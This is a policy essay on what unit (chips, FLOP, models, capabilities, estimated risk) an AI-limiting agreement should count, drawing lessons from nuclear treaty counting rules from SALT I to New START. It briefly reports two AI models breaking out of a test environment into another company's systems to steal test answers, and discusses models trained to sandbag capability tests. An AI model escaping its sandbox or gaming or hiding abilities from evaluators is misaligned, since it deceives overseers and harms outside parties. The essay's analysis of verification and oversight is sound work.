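# Choosing the unit of account for limiting advanced AI

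## What a limit on AI has to count, and how to judge a unit

Any agreement or safety policy that limits something needs a unit of account, which is the thing the limit is stated in. Nuclear treaties have used launchers and, later, warheads. For advanced AI, the candidates include computer chips, electricity, arithmetic operations, trained models, running copies of models, the actions those copies take, test scores, and the estimated probability of a disaster. These units differ in how easily an outsider can count them, how easily a developer can lower the count without becoming safer, and how closely the count follows the danger.

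If two governments agree to limit advanced AI, their agreement has to specify a number and a unit. If the limit is 100,000 chips, inspectors can visit buildings and count them, but better software will let the same chips do more every year without anyone breaking the agreement. A limit of a 1% chance of catastrophe would directly address what both governments fear, but each would have to work out the percentage for itself.

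The United States and China have not publicly got as far as that sentence. In September 2026, the two governments agreed to set up a line of communication for AI-related incidents, as Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*. They also planned talks that the White House calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. In November, their presidents agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how that will work.

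On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", in which they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and they did not name a unit. The blogger thezvi, who reprinted the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, thinks the broad wording let people sign without endorsing a particular view of the risks. Naming a unit would probably also have reduced the number of signatures, since every candidate unit would restrict some companies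 more than others.

A lab that slows down alone loses ground to the labs that don't, which Axios described as a prisoner's dilemma in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. A joint slowdown solves this problem only if each lab can check the others, and for that someone has to name a unit to count. Sponsors of state AI safety laws urged the labs to negotiate a pacing framework that third parties could verify, in a September letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026). Two months later, the policy writer Leicht (2026) still complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that no one knows what pacing means or how to implement it.

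One early answer to the statement, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, gives an idea of how many nouns a single aim can produce. The group wants to reduce the risk of human extinction or permanent disempowerment. Its proposals would limit, among other things:

- the share of computing power a company may keep for its own research, by requiring it to spend perhaps 70% on outside customers and 25% on published safety work;
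- the age of the models it may use for AI research, which would have to be at least nine months old;
- the monthly risk of catastrophe it may run, for example 1%.

### From chips to effects

Following an AI system from its hardware to the harm it may cause helps in comparing the candidate units. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) divides a system's life into development and deployment, but a finer division is more useful for counting.

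A company first buys thousands of specialised chips, installs them in a data centre and supplies them with power. It then uses them to train a model. During training, the chips process large amounts of data and adjust the numbers inside the model, called its weights, until the model does its tasks well. Engineers measure this work in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part, and the total used to train a model is its training compute. The company saves the weights from time to time. These saved copies, called checkpoints, are the first things in the process whose abilities anyone can test.

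The developer or a customer then loads a checkpoint onto chips and runs it, which engineers call inference. Many copies can run at once, each on its own task, and each running copy is an instance. Some instances only answer questions. Others work as agents, which pursue a task over many steps and use software tools to send messages, change files and run code. The last stage is the effect of these answers and actions on people.

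| Stage | What there is to observe | Units that could state a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Hardware in a building, drawing power | Chips, computing speed, megawatts |
| Training | Operations that set the weights | FLOP |
| Checkpoint | A saved model that testers can examine | Models, versions, capability scores |
| Running copies | Instances at work on chips | Instances, computing time |
| Actions | Steps that agents take with tools | Actions, by number or by kind |
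| Effects | Harm, or a forecast of it | Estimated risk |

Lower rows lie closer to the harm and are mostly harder to count. Sastry and colleagues point out that AI chips are physical objects from a very concentrated supply chain, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and share. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, governments would also have to monitor inference once a dangerous checkpoint exists. They could look for forbidden workloads or verify that chips run only approved models, but either might be prohibitively difficult.

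The table simplifies how AI is developed. Better data and better algorithms improve a model without increasing the count of chips or operations. The stages also form a loop, because running copies of a model now write code and produce training data for the next one, which is why the AI Futures Project wants to restrict the models that companies use for research. A developer can also use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, to acquire abilities that came from somebody else's training compute.

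### Unit, counting rule and level

Drafters of a limit have to make three separate decisions that public debate tends to merge. They have to choose the unit, which is what is counted; the level, which is the number of units at which the limit is set; and the counting rule, which defines what counts as one unit and how many units each object adds to the total.

In the blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (November 2026) suggest that companies shift computing power away from research that makes models more capable. Their unit is the share of a company's computing power that goes to such research, and they examine a limit of 15%. In their example, a company under no limit uses 64%. Most of the difficulty is in the counting rule. Somebody has to define which research improves capabilities, add up hours on chips of different speeds, and decide how to count computing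 time that serves customers when the company later trains on the results.

Deciding which activities count toward a cap can matter as much as setting its level. Suppose a company uses 14% of its computing power for admitted capabilities research and another 5% to serve customer traffic that it trains on. Under a 15% cap, the company complies if the rule ignores the traffic, but is in breach at 19% if the rule includes it.

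In its survey of verification mechanisms, *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) explains that a "compute threshold" may refer to a total number of operations (FLOP) or to a speed (FLOP per second). Other measures of chip performance exist too. If only speed is capped, a developer can reach any total by training for longer. For example, a cluster that performs 10^19 operations per second reaches 10^26 operations in 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. A cap on the total for each model still allows a developer to own any number of chips and train many models just under the limit.

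A rule can be ambiguous even when its unit is precisely defined. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same computing speed. Anyone can do that conversion, but the commentary acknowledges that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips, so two honest inspectors could count different totals in the same building.

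### What the limit is for

The purpose comes before the unit, because it determines how much error the parties can live with.

A ceiling is a limit that nobody may exceed. *The Closing Window* examines a ceiling under which governments prohibit training runs above a set amount of compute, and move every large cluster of AI chips into monitored data centres so that they can enforce the ban. A trigger is a threshold above which the activity may continue but brings duties such as notice, testing or review. The European Union's AI Act has a trigger at 10^25 FLOP of training compute, above which a general-purpose model's provider must, among other things, evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. A unit that is too rough for a ceiling may still be good enough for a trigger, because a provider whose harmless model is caught by a trigger loses some time and money on tests,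 whereas a ceiling would prevent anyone from having the model.

Some limits exist mainly to give early warning. The figure they rely on has to be available before the danger arises, and it can be useful even without a cap. Lifland (2026) proposes something like this in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*. Companies would regularly report how they divide their computing power between research, safety work and customers, outside auditors would check the reports, and restrictions could follow later.

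Another aim is to slow progress. Lifland defines pacing as delaying when developers reach a given level of capability, and a fixed ceiling on training compute does this only for a while. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects AI to keep improving under such a ceiling, even one below the amounts companies commonly use, because data and algorithms would keep getting better. Leicht distinguishes limits on inputs, safety standards that developers must meet before going further, and speed limits on progress. Limits on inputs require a count of resources, while speed limits require some measure of capability gained per month, which is much harder to agree on.

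The parties also need to know why they want the limit, and they may not agree. Finke, discussing the conditions for relaxing a limit, lists possible reasons that include AI systems escaping human control, military AI that upsets deterrence, engineered pandemics and rising unemployment. The same difficulty arises when the parties sign. A government that fears engineered pandemics has to worry about even one model with dangerous knowledge of biology, because a single leaked copy may be enough to cause harm. A government that fears mass unemployment cares mostly about how many copies are at work. These two governments could sign the same communiqué but want it to limit different things.

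### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes compute, capability and risk thresholds. A compute threshold is based on the number of operations used in training, and the paper recommends it as a first filter to pick out models that deserve closer scrutiny and some precautionary security. A capability threshold is based on what a model can do, such as give working instructions for acquiring a biological weapon. The paper recommends it as the main trigger for further safety measures, up to and including a pause. A risk threshold is based on the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, it might require that a model not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a given amount of economic damage by more than a set number of percentage points.

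Koessler and colleagues argue that risk thresholds are ideal in theory, because the goal is to avoid harm, but that in practice risk estimates are too unreliable to settle a decision. They therefore advise companies to define risk thresholds, use them to help choose capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions.

They argue that compute should not determine whether a risky activity may go ahead, because it is only an indirect proxy for risk. A proxy is a quantity that people count in place of the danger because they can observe it more easily. Training compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself an imperfect proxy for risk, since risk also depends on how many people want to misuse a model, how competent they are, and how well society has prepared. An error can enter at either step, so a model below the compute limit may be dangerous and one above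 it may be harmless. On this view, regulators can use such a rough measure to decide where to look, but should not use it to decide whether a company may train or release a model.

The draft treaty does what Koessler and colleagues advise against, but timing gives it a fair defence. A developer can forecast training compute before a run begins, but nobody can test a model until there is a checkpoint, and by then someone may be able to steal it. Testing can also be dangerous. Nolan reports that in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an internal test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. Koessler and colleagues were also writing for companies and regulators, who can stop a project when a test goes badly, whereas rival governments may have no tester they both trust.

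Their argument therefore holds wherever a trusted tester exists and can act in time. Elsewhere, a compute ceiling is defensible as a deliberately crude ban, if its drafters accept that it will stop some harmless runs and allow some dangerous ones.

### Three tests for a unit

#### Measurability

Who holds the record, when do they know the figure, and how large is the error?

A rival can trust some records more than others. Chip makers record how many chips they ship and power companies record how much electricity they deliver, both for their own reasons. The log of a training run usually belongs to the company that the limit is meant to restrain, so outsiders need access. Amodei (2026) promised "embedded evaluators" for this purpose in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Anthropic has committed to giving an outside team ongoing access much like an employee's.

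Some units are unsuitable for some purposes because they can't be measured early enough. Chips can be counted before training starts, but capabilities can be tested only after at least part of the training. Actual harm can be counted only after it has happened, when the count is useful only for assigning blame.

In the longer version of the reallocation proposal, the website *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) would have each company log its workloads in GPU-hours, meaning hours of use of one AI chip. They think their basic method would fail against companies determined to cheat, but that extra auditing could hold the error to about 6%. Such concrete figures are rare, but this one is a projection that no adversarial audit has yet confirmed. Drafters also need to compare any error figure with the level of the cap. Under a 15% cap, an error of six percentage points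 would let a company reach 21% unnoticed, while an error of 6% of the capped amount would be less than one point.

A willing company can already add up its own computing operations, but engineers have not yet delivered a way to prove the total to a suspicious rival without opening every trade secret to inspection. This difference may explain why experts seem to disagree about whether compute is measurable. Sastry and colleagues wrote in 2024 that computing power is easy to measure, report and verify. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that international proposals depend on tools that do not yet exist at the required standard, including on-chip meters and cryptographic proof that a training run followed the rules.

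#### Resistance to gaming

What is the cheapest way to lower the count without lowering the danger, and what trace does it leave?

Companies will find the easiest way to meet a limit while still improving their models. For example, the AI Futures Project points out that a company required to use 70% of its computing power to serve outside customers could have one of those customers generate training data and send it back. The company would still meet the requirement, and the data would improve its next model. Because this workaround leaves evidence in contracts and large data transfers, the group proposes banning companies from buying AI-generated data or training on customers' data, and having auditors with wide access to the company check that it complies.

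Companies can game capability scores in a different way, by training a model to do badly on the test. The AI Futures Project expects that auditors could usually catch this by training the model further on the tested tasks, which should bring out the hidden ability, and by searching the company's research records for signs of the deception. Risk estimates may be the easiest to manipulate. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies can exploit the uncertainty in the process to get the result they want, and this kind of manipulation leaves little evidence. They suggest splitting the estimate among separate assessors. For example, one person could judge how much a model helps someone acquire a biological agent, and another how much it helps them release it.

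A party can also exploit whatever the limit doesn't count. Lifland argues that the basic way to evade nearly any limit on research inputs is to do the forbidden work on chips that nobody effectively monitors. A party with enough hidden capacity, or enough material saved for when the limit ends, can attempt a breakout, a fast move from compliance to well above the limit. Under a pause on training, for instance, a company might generate data in advance and use it as soon as training resumes. A drafter should therefore ask what a party could assemble in a month from things the rule does not count.

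#### Relation to risk

Does the same count mean the same danger next year?

A fixed compute limit does not keep the same meaning over time. If better algorithms halved the operations needed for a given ability every year, a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP would after three years admit models that would have taken 8 × 10^26 FLOP when the agreement was signed. The parties would have to halve the ceiling every year to keep it equally strict. A limit on capability can also become stricter than it needs to be, because a model that could seriously damage poorly defended software this year may do much less once defenders have repaired it.

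A unit can also track danger in general and still slow development at the wrong time. The AI Futures Project found this with its own proposals. A constant cap on the share of computing power that goes to research adds most of its extra time while models are still fairly weak, when that time is least valuable. The group's modelling suggests that the rule about nine-month-old models does better because it allows faster progress early on and slows it more at high levels of capability.

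Finke observes that verifiability generally trades off against accuracy, because the things that bear most directly on danger, such as progress in safety research, are hard to establish beyond dispute. For relaxing a limit, Finke tentatively ranks accuracy first, the sovereignty of the parties second, and verifiability third. That ranking depends on governments fearing AI about as much as their predecessors feared nuclear war in the 1960s. Governments that fear each other more than the technology would probably put verifiability first and choose a unit nearer the top of the table.

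## How nuclear treaties changed what they counted

The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, spent decades working out what to count in each other's nuclear arsenals. Five of the agreements they signed between 1972 and 2010 each took a different approach.

Each government feared the other's warheads, the parts of a weapon that explode. Warheads are hard to count from outside because they are small and sit in the nose of a missile or in a guarded bunker. The equipment that delivers them is much larger. Intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) stand in underground silos or on heavy trucks, submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs) sit in tubes inside a submarine, and heavy bombers park on airfields. A silo, missile truck or submarine tube is called a launcher. One missile can release several warheads, each inside a re-entry vehicle, a cone that protects it from heat as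 it falls through the atmosphere. Once engineers could aim each warhead at a different target, the number of launchers gave little indication of the number of warheads.

### SALT I: launchers that satellites could see

In 1972, neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would let the other's inspectors into its missile bases. They had already failed in 1963 to agree on how many inspections a year were needed to police a full ban on nuclear tests. But each could use satellite photographs to see the other's missile silos and its submarines in port.

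The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) therefore produced an Interim Agreement that froze launchers. Neither side could start building fixed silos after July 1, 1972, which held the United States to 1,054 and the Soviet Union to 1,618, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*. The United States could go from 656 submarine launch tubes to 710 and the Soviet Union from 740 to 950, but each had to dismantle an older launcher for every tube it added.

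*SALT I*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's copy of the agreement, includes the promises that made this count possible. Each government would check the other with its own "national technical means", which mostly meant satellites. Each also promised not to interfere with the other's equipment or deliberately hide things from it.

The negotiators saw several ways around a limit on launchers and blocked only some. Since a government could put a bigger missile in an existing silo, both sides agreed not to increase the present dimensions of silos by more than 10–15%. The wording is unclear on whether both depth and width could grow, and a silo 15% deeper and 15% wider has about 52% more volume. The agreement also banned converting launchers for light missiles into launchers for heavy ones, but the Soviet delegation would not accept a common definition of "heavy", so the Americans could only put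 their own on record. The Americans also dropped a proposal to ban missile launchers on trucks, but declared that they would consider such launchers inconsistent with the agreement's aims.

The largest gap was that no article limited warheads. Article IV let both sides modernise and replace their missiles, so a government could replace a single-warhead missile in a silo with one that carried three warheads and still have one launcher.

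Both countries deployed missiles with multiple warheads on a large scale. The Federation of American Scientists reproduces the figures that the two governments agreed on for SALT II, as of November 1, 1978. The United States still had 1,054 land-based launchers and 656 on submarines, but 1,046 of these 1,710 were now for missiles with multiple warheads. The Soviet Union had 704 such launchers out of 2,348. It had also replaced old launchers with new ones, and had 220 fewer silos and 210 more submarine tubes than in 1972.

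The United States had begun to deploy missiles with multiple warheads in 1970, before the freeze, and the freeze left these as the obvious way to add striking power. Each Minuteman III missile could carry three warheads, so 550 silos could hold 1,650 warheads and still count as 550.

### SALT II: one test changes the count for a whole type

The two leaders signed the next treaty, SALT II, in 1979, but it never entered into force. It had to deal with missiles that looked alike from above but carried different loads. Satellites could not show what was inside a silo, but each side could follow the other's test flights, during which a missile releases its re-entry vehicles. The treaty therefore based its counting rule on those tests.

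The *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, as published by the American Presidency Project, counted a launcher as a multiple-warhead launcher if it was "of the types developed and tested" for such missiles. Under an agreed statement attached to the treaty (copy at Law Insider), if a government had developed and tested one launcher for a multiple-warhead missile, every launcher of that type counted, except those it used for tests and training. A government therefore could not exempt a particular silo by claiming that it held the single-warhead version of the missile.

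This was an early form of attribution rule, which assigns every object of a type an agreed value, whatever it actually carries. Any doubt counts against the owner, so a government that wants a lower count has to build a missile that is visibly a different type and never test it with several warheads.

SALT II also brought bombers into the total. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation gives the limits as 2,400 missile launchers and bombers on entry into force and 2,250 by January 1, 1985. Within these totals, Article V allowed at most 1,320 multiple-warhead missiles and bombers with long-range cruise missiles combined, of which no more than 1,200 could be missiles. On the 1978 figures, the Soviet Union had 2,504 launchers and bombers and would have had to remove about a hundred at once. The negotiators had found a way to count multiple-warhead missiles, the most worrying kind, but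 they set the limit high enough for both sides to build more. The United States could have added 154 and the Soviet Union 496.

The treaty also settled the old argument about heavy missiles by defining them as missiles that weighed more at launch, or could throw more weight towards a target, than the heaviest light missile already in service. But the unit was still the launcher, so a missile with three warheads and a missile with ten each counted as one.

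### START I: an agreed number for every type

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991 (START I) finally limited warheads. It allowed each side 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missile launchers and bombers. Of these warheads, no more than 4,900 could be on ballistic missiles, including at most 1,540 on heavy ICBMs and 1,100 on mobile ICBMs. The treaty also set a limit of 3,600 metric tons on the total weight each side's missiles could throw.

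*The New START Treaty* (2019), a Congressional Research Service report that compares the successive counting rules, explains how each side calculated the other's warheads without counting them directly. Each side counted the other's launchers, assumed that every working launcher held a working missile, and multiplied by the number of warheads listed for that missile type in a shared database. For most types, this was the highest number that the owner had ever tested the missile with.

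If a treaty sets a missile's warhead count from its tests, a government could test with fewer warheads than it plans to use. For example, a missile could perform the manoeuvres for releasing ten re-entry vehicles while carrying only six. START addressed this by counting every release manoeuvre a missile performed in a test, even if it released nothing, according to the text reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists. Manoeuvres for releasing decoys were exempt only if they looked different from those for releasing re-entry vehicles.

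Better access made this more demanding rule possible. Steven Pifer, a retired US diplomat, explains in *New START* (2010) that each side agreed, with limited exceptions, not to encrypt the data its missiles transmitted during tests. Inspectors could visit bases to confirm that a missile did not carry more warheads than the number assigned to its type. A maximum is much easier to verify than an exact load, because any lower number also passes. Satellites could not keep track of missiles on trucks, so American inspectors watched them leave the factory at Votkinsk, in Russia.

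Attribution overcounts warheads when missiles carry fewer than the number attributed to them, and START I only partly corrected for this. Under a procedure called downloading, a government could remove a set number of re-entry vehicles from every ICBM at a base, or from every SLBM on submarines based on a particular ocean, and then lower the number in the database. Each side could deduct at most 1,250 warheads, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Requiring the same change across a whole base probably made it easier to check, since inspecting one missile would show how many warheads each of the others carried.

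Bombers could count as fewer warheads than they were able to carry. An American bomber equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as 10 warheads, although it could carry up to 20. Its Soviet equivalent counted as 8, although it could carry up to 16. These rates applied to the first 150 American and 180 Soviet bombers of this kind, and any beyond that counted at their actual number of cruise missiles. A bomber without such missiles counted as one warhead, even if it could carry 16 or more bombs and short-range missiles. Pifer attributes the lower counts to American negotiators, who argued that bombers are less suited to a surprise attack because they are slow, have to get past air defences and can be called back.

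Over time, the number of warheads the treaty attributed to each country diverged from the number actually deployed. By July 2009, the treaty attributed more than 5,900 warheads to the United States, almost 2.7 times the roughly 2,200 it deployed. Russia's attributed total was almost 3,900, about 1.5 times the 2,600 to 2,700 that most analysts estimated it deployed. Part of the American excess came from 100 silos that the United States had emptied but not destroyed. An empty silo still counted as if it were full until its owner blew it up or excavated it to a set depth.

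### The Moscow Treaty: a limit without a counting rule

In the 2002 Moscow Treaty, the United States and Russia agreed to limit their deployed strategic warheads to 1,700–2,200 each. The treaty did not limit missiles or bombers, and it did not define "deployed strategic warhead". According to the Congressional Research Service, each side chose its own definition. The United States counted the warheads on its missiles and the bomber weapons stored near its bombers. Russia counted no bomber weapons, because none were on the aircraft.

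The Moscow Treaty had no verification provisions and required each government to report its warhead total only once, on December 31, 2012. START I's inspections continued until that treaty expired in December 2009, so the two sides could still inspect each other's missiles for most of the time the Moscow Treaty was in force. New START replaced the Moscow Treaty in February 2011, before the report was due.

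Even a loose definition affected what people did. Hans Kristensen, a nuclear weapons analyst writing for the Federation of American Scientists in 2010, noted that the American definition covered weapons at bomber bases but not in central storage. He found that the United States had moved large numbers of bombs and cruise missiles from the bases to central storage, which lowered the count without dismantling any weapons. The move still mattered, because a bomb in a distant depot takes longer to use, but an outsider who saw the total fall could not tell whether weapons had been moved or dismantled.

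A range is also an odd way to state a ceiling, because later cuts can be measured from either end. US officials measured from the top and called New START's limit of 1,550 a cut of 30%. *The "New START" Agreement*, a critique from New Paradigms Forum, measured from the bottom and pointed out that a country already at 1,700 would have to remove only 150 warheads, or less than 9%.

### New START: the warheads actually on the missiles

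Presidents Obama and Medvedev signed New START in April 2010. It limited each side to:

- 1,550 deployed warheads;
- 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers;
- 800 launchers and heavy bombers in total, whether deployed or not.

For missiles, the treaty stopped attributing a fixed number of warheads to each type. Article III, in NTI's *New START Treaty*, defines the number of warheads as "the number of reentry vehicles emplaced" on deployed ICBMs and SLBMs. Two missiles of the same type could now count differently, and removing a warhead lowered the owner's count. This suited the United States in particular. Under START I, each of its Trident D-5 submarine missiles counted as eight warheads, but the number the US Navy loaded varied by missile, and most or all carried fewer than eight.

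Counting the warheads actually loaded on missiles requires inspections. The two sides exchanged figures every six months, and each could carry out ten inspections a year of deployed weapons. On arrival, inspectors received a list of the number of warheads on each missile at the base. They then chose one missile at random and checked it. Because the host had to commit to a figure for every missile before learning which one would be checked, it couldn't prepare just one missile to match its declared figure and show them that one.

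This kind of spot check catches large violations but can miss small ones. Suppose a country has 640 missiles and puts an extra warhead on 64 of them. If all ten annual inspections go to missiles chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one violation is about 65% in a year and 96% over three years. If only six missiles carry extra warheads, the chance is about 9% in a year. Pifer says verification is meant to detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond, and six warheads out of more than a thousand would hardly be significant.

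The drafters also avoided questions that inspectors could not easily answer. Telling a conventional warhead on a missile from a nuclear one would have required much more intrusive inspection, so every warhead on a ballistic missile counted as nuclear. The drafters kept some attribution rules. For example, a sealed launch canister counted as containing a missile from the time it left the plant that filled it until someone fired the missile or removed it for elimination. Each kind of object began to count at a visible event. A silo counted once its door was first installed and closed, and an ICBM once it first left its factory.

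The treaty did not limit stored warheads, short-range nuclear weapons or the number of missiles in storage, although the owner had to keep those missiles at declared sites and report their movements. Russia argued that some of its new long-range weapons should not count because they did not meet the treaty's definitions of a deployed missile launcher or a heavy bomber.

### One warhead per bomber

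New START counted each deployed heavy bomber as one warhead, no matter how many it could carry. This rule was simpler than START I's but much less accurate.

Neither country keeps nuclear weapons on its bombers from day to day, so an inspector who counted the weapons on board would find none. The Congressional Research Service calls the number the negotiators chose instead arbitrary, and Pifer calls it "somewhat arbitrary", but both present it as a way to give bombers some weight in a treaty that otherwise counts what is actually loaded.

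New START counted each bomber as one weapon, which Kristensen called a "fake" counting rule. By his estimate, if the rule had applied in 2010, the United States would have counted about 1,650 warheads when it had 2,100, and Russia about 1,740 when it had 2,600. The rule would have left out around 1,310 weapons, more than all the other nuclear-armed states had combined. A base with 22 B-52 bombers would count as 22 weapons even if its bunkers held hundreds. Since New START had no separate limits for missiles and bombers, a country could use the room this left under the warhead limit to put more warheads on fast ballistic missiles. Kristensen concluded that the two countries could end up deploying more strategic warheads than the Moscow Treaty would have allowed.

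The practical argument explains why the drafters couldn't count actual loads on bombers, but not why they counted each bomber as one weapon. Kristensen asked why, if the number had to be arbitrary, it wasn't 10, as in START I, or 12, the middle of the range such bombers can carry. The older argument that bombers are less dangerous than missiles supports a discount, but hardly one of more than 90%. Kristensen also reports, citing US officials, that Washington wanted to count real bomber weapons and that Russia refused inspections of the storage bunkers. If so, the obstacle was access, and the United States accepted an inaccurate count of bomber weapons in exchange for a treaty that counted missile warheads well.

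The cap of 700 deployed missiles and bombers limited abuse of this rule, because a country that had reached 700 had to give up a missile for each bomber it added. But a country could still gain from the exchange. Replacing a submarine missile carrying 4 warheads with a bomber able to carry 16 would lower its official warhead count by 3 and let it carry 12 more weapons.

### One force under each rule

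A hypothetical arsenal shows how far these rules differ. The country has 400 land-based missiles, which can carry 3 warheads each but are loaded with 1, and 240 submarine-launched missiles, which can carry 8 each but are loaded with 4. It has tested both types with full loads. It also has 60 bombers, each equipped for 16 long-range cruise missiles.

| Rule | Calculation | Count | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
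| SALT I: missile launchers | 400 + 240 | 640 | For the US, 1,054 silos and up to 710 tubes |
| SALT II: launchers and bombers | 400 + 240 + 60 | 700 | 2,400, then 2,250 |
| START I: attributed warheads, at the US bomber rate | 400 × 3 + 240 × 8 + 60 × 10 | 3,720 | 6,000 |
| Moscow Treaty: Russian definition | 400 × 1 + 240 × 4 | 1,360 | 2,200 |
| Moscow Treaty: US definition, with full bomber loads stored at the bases | 400 × 1 + 240 × 4 + 60 × 16 | 2,320 | 2,200 |
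| New START: warheads | 400 × 1 + 240 × 4 + 60 × 1 | 1,420 | 1,550 |
| No treaty: missiles as loaded, bombers full | 400 × 1 + 240 × 4 + 60 × 16 | 2,320 | None |

The country is exactly at New START's limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers and 130 below its warhead limit, so it complies if it has no more than 100 other launchers and bombers. Under the Moscow Treaty, it complies if it uses the Russian definition but is 120 warheads over the limit if it uses the American one. It could then comply by moving 120 cruise missiles to a depot.

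Moving from START I's counting rule to New START's lowers the total from 3,720 to 1,420, a drop of 62%, although the force itself is unchanged. The State Department fact sheet *Central Warhead and Delivery Vehicle Limits of the New START Treaty* makes this kind of comparison when it describes the new warhead limit as 74% lower than START I's. Both limits are correct, but START I's applied to attributed warheads, while New START's applied mostly to actual ones. When negotiators change the counting rule, they need to recount the existing force under the new rule before anyone announces a reduction.

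Downloading would have reduced the START I figure from 3,720 to no lower than 2,470, because the country could have deducted at most 1,250 of the 1,760 places it has left empty on its missiles. At the Soviet rate of 8 warheads per bomber, the total before any deduction would have been 3,600.

### Warheads in reserve

Those 1,760 empty places are also a breakout capacity. If the country has kept the warheads, it can put them back and raise its missiles' load from 1,360 to 3,120 without adding a launcher. START I's count of 3,720 was inaccurate about the current load but fairly close to the 4,080 weapons the force could carry with every missile and bomber full. New START's count was far more accurate about the current load but reflected almost none of this potential growth.

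The United States was in a similar position in 2010. New START did not require either country to destroy warheads, and the United States planned to reach the limit of 1,550 mainly by taking warheads off its missiles and, at least at first, storing many of them. Pifer estimated that it could return to perhaps more than 3,000 deployed warheads within months, and saw this as useful insurance against Russian cheating. Kristensen urged Washington to shrink the reserve, because Russia's missiles were already loaded close to capacity and it had little room to respond in kind.

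Such an advantage can shift. Rose Gottemoeller, who had led the American negotiating team for New START, told a Senate committee in February 2026 that Russia could sprint ahead if both sides began loading extra warheads (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). She was warning about speed, which depends on crews, transport and workshops as much as on empty places for warheads.

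### What happened when New START ended

For its last three years, New START still limited actual warheads on paper, but without the inspections and data that had made the limit checkable. On-site inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. In February 2021 the two governments extended the treaty by five years, the only extension it allowed. Russia suspended the treaty in February 2023 (Russian Foreign Ministry, *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia*, 2026). A month later, a senior Russian diplomat said that Moscow had stopped sharing information about its nuclear forces, including notices of missile tests (Isachenkov, *Russia stops sharing missile test info with US, opens drills*, 2023).

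The treaty expired on February 5, 2026. In September 2025, President Putin had proposed that both sides informally keep to its main limits for another year. President Trump at first called this a good idea, but the United States never formally replied. On the day the treaty expired, Trump called instead for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty".

No legally binding limit on the size of either arsenal has been in force since the treaty expired. On February 11, Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov told the Russian parliament that Russia would keep to the old limits for as long as the United States did not exceed them. Russia can withdraw that promise at any time, and no inspectors check whether it is kept. The US government has made no matching commitment. A day after the expiry, Thomas DiNanno, its undersecretary of state for arms control, said that the United States retained "non-deployed nuclear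 capacity" that it could use if the president directed it to.

New START never limited nuclear stockpiles, although some news reports, including Sobhan's *New START* (2026), described the change as the end of such limits. Each country is believed to have more than 5,000 warheads, so the 1,550 that the treaty allowed in its count were less than a third of them.

Talks on a replacement had not begun by late September, when a Kremlin spokesman said they should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). On November 19, the American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen and declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Their declaration contained no reductions and no timetable for negotiations (Lotz, 2026, *Trump, Putin and Xi end historic nuclear summit with no major deal*). The presidents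 promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but Putin acknowledged that nobody would have to comply with the summit's decisions (The Korea Times, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*).

The governments also disagree about what a new treaty should count. DiNanno wants it to cover all Russian nuclear weapons, including the short-range ones that New START left out, and to address the growth of China's arsenal. China has a little over 600 warheads, according to The Brandon Sun's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026), and argues that the two much larger powers should cut first. A party that is far behind in the unit a treaty counts has little reason to accept a freeze.

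### Lessons for a limit on AI

The first agreement, in 1972, limited launchers because both governments could count them without anyone's permission, even though launchers were already a poor measure of destructive power. Both governments also had to promise to keep their launchers visible. An AI agreement that counts data centres would need a similar promise, since an owner can put chips underground or spread them over many ordinary buildings.

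Drafters should expect growth in whatever they leave out. In the 1970s the number of warheads per missile grew, and after 2010 the number of bomber weapons or stored warheads could have. A limit on AI training would likewise leave the number of running copies free to grow. A unit with such a gap may still be worth using, because a partial limit may be all that the parties can check. But before signing, they should estimate how much the uncounted part could grow while the agreement lasts. The United States already had missiles with multiple warheads in service in 1972, so the largest gap in SALT I, the lack of a limit on warheads per missile, was not hard to foresee.

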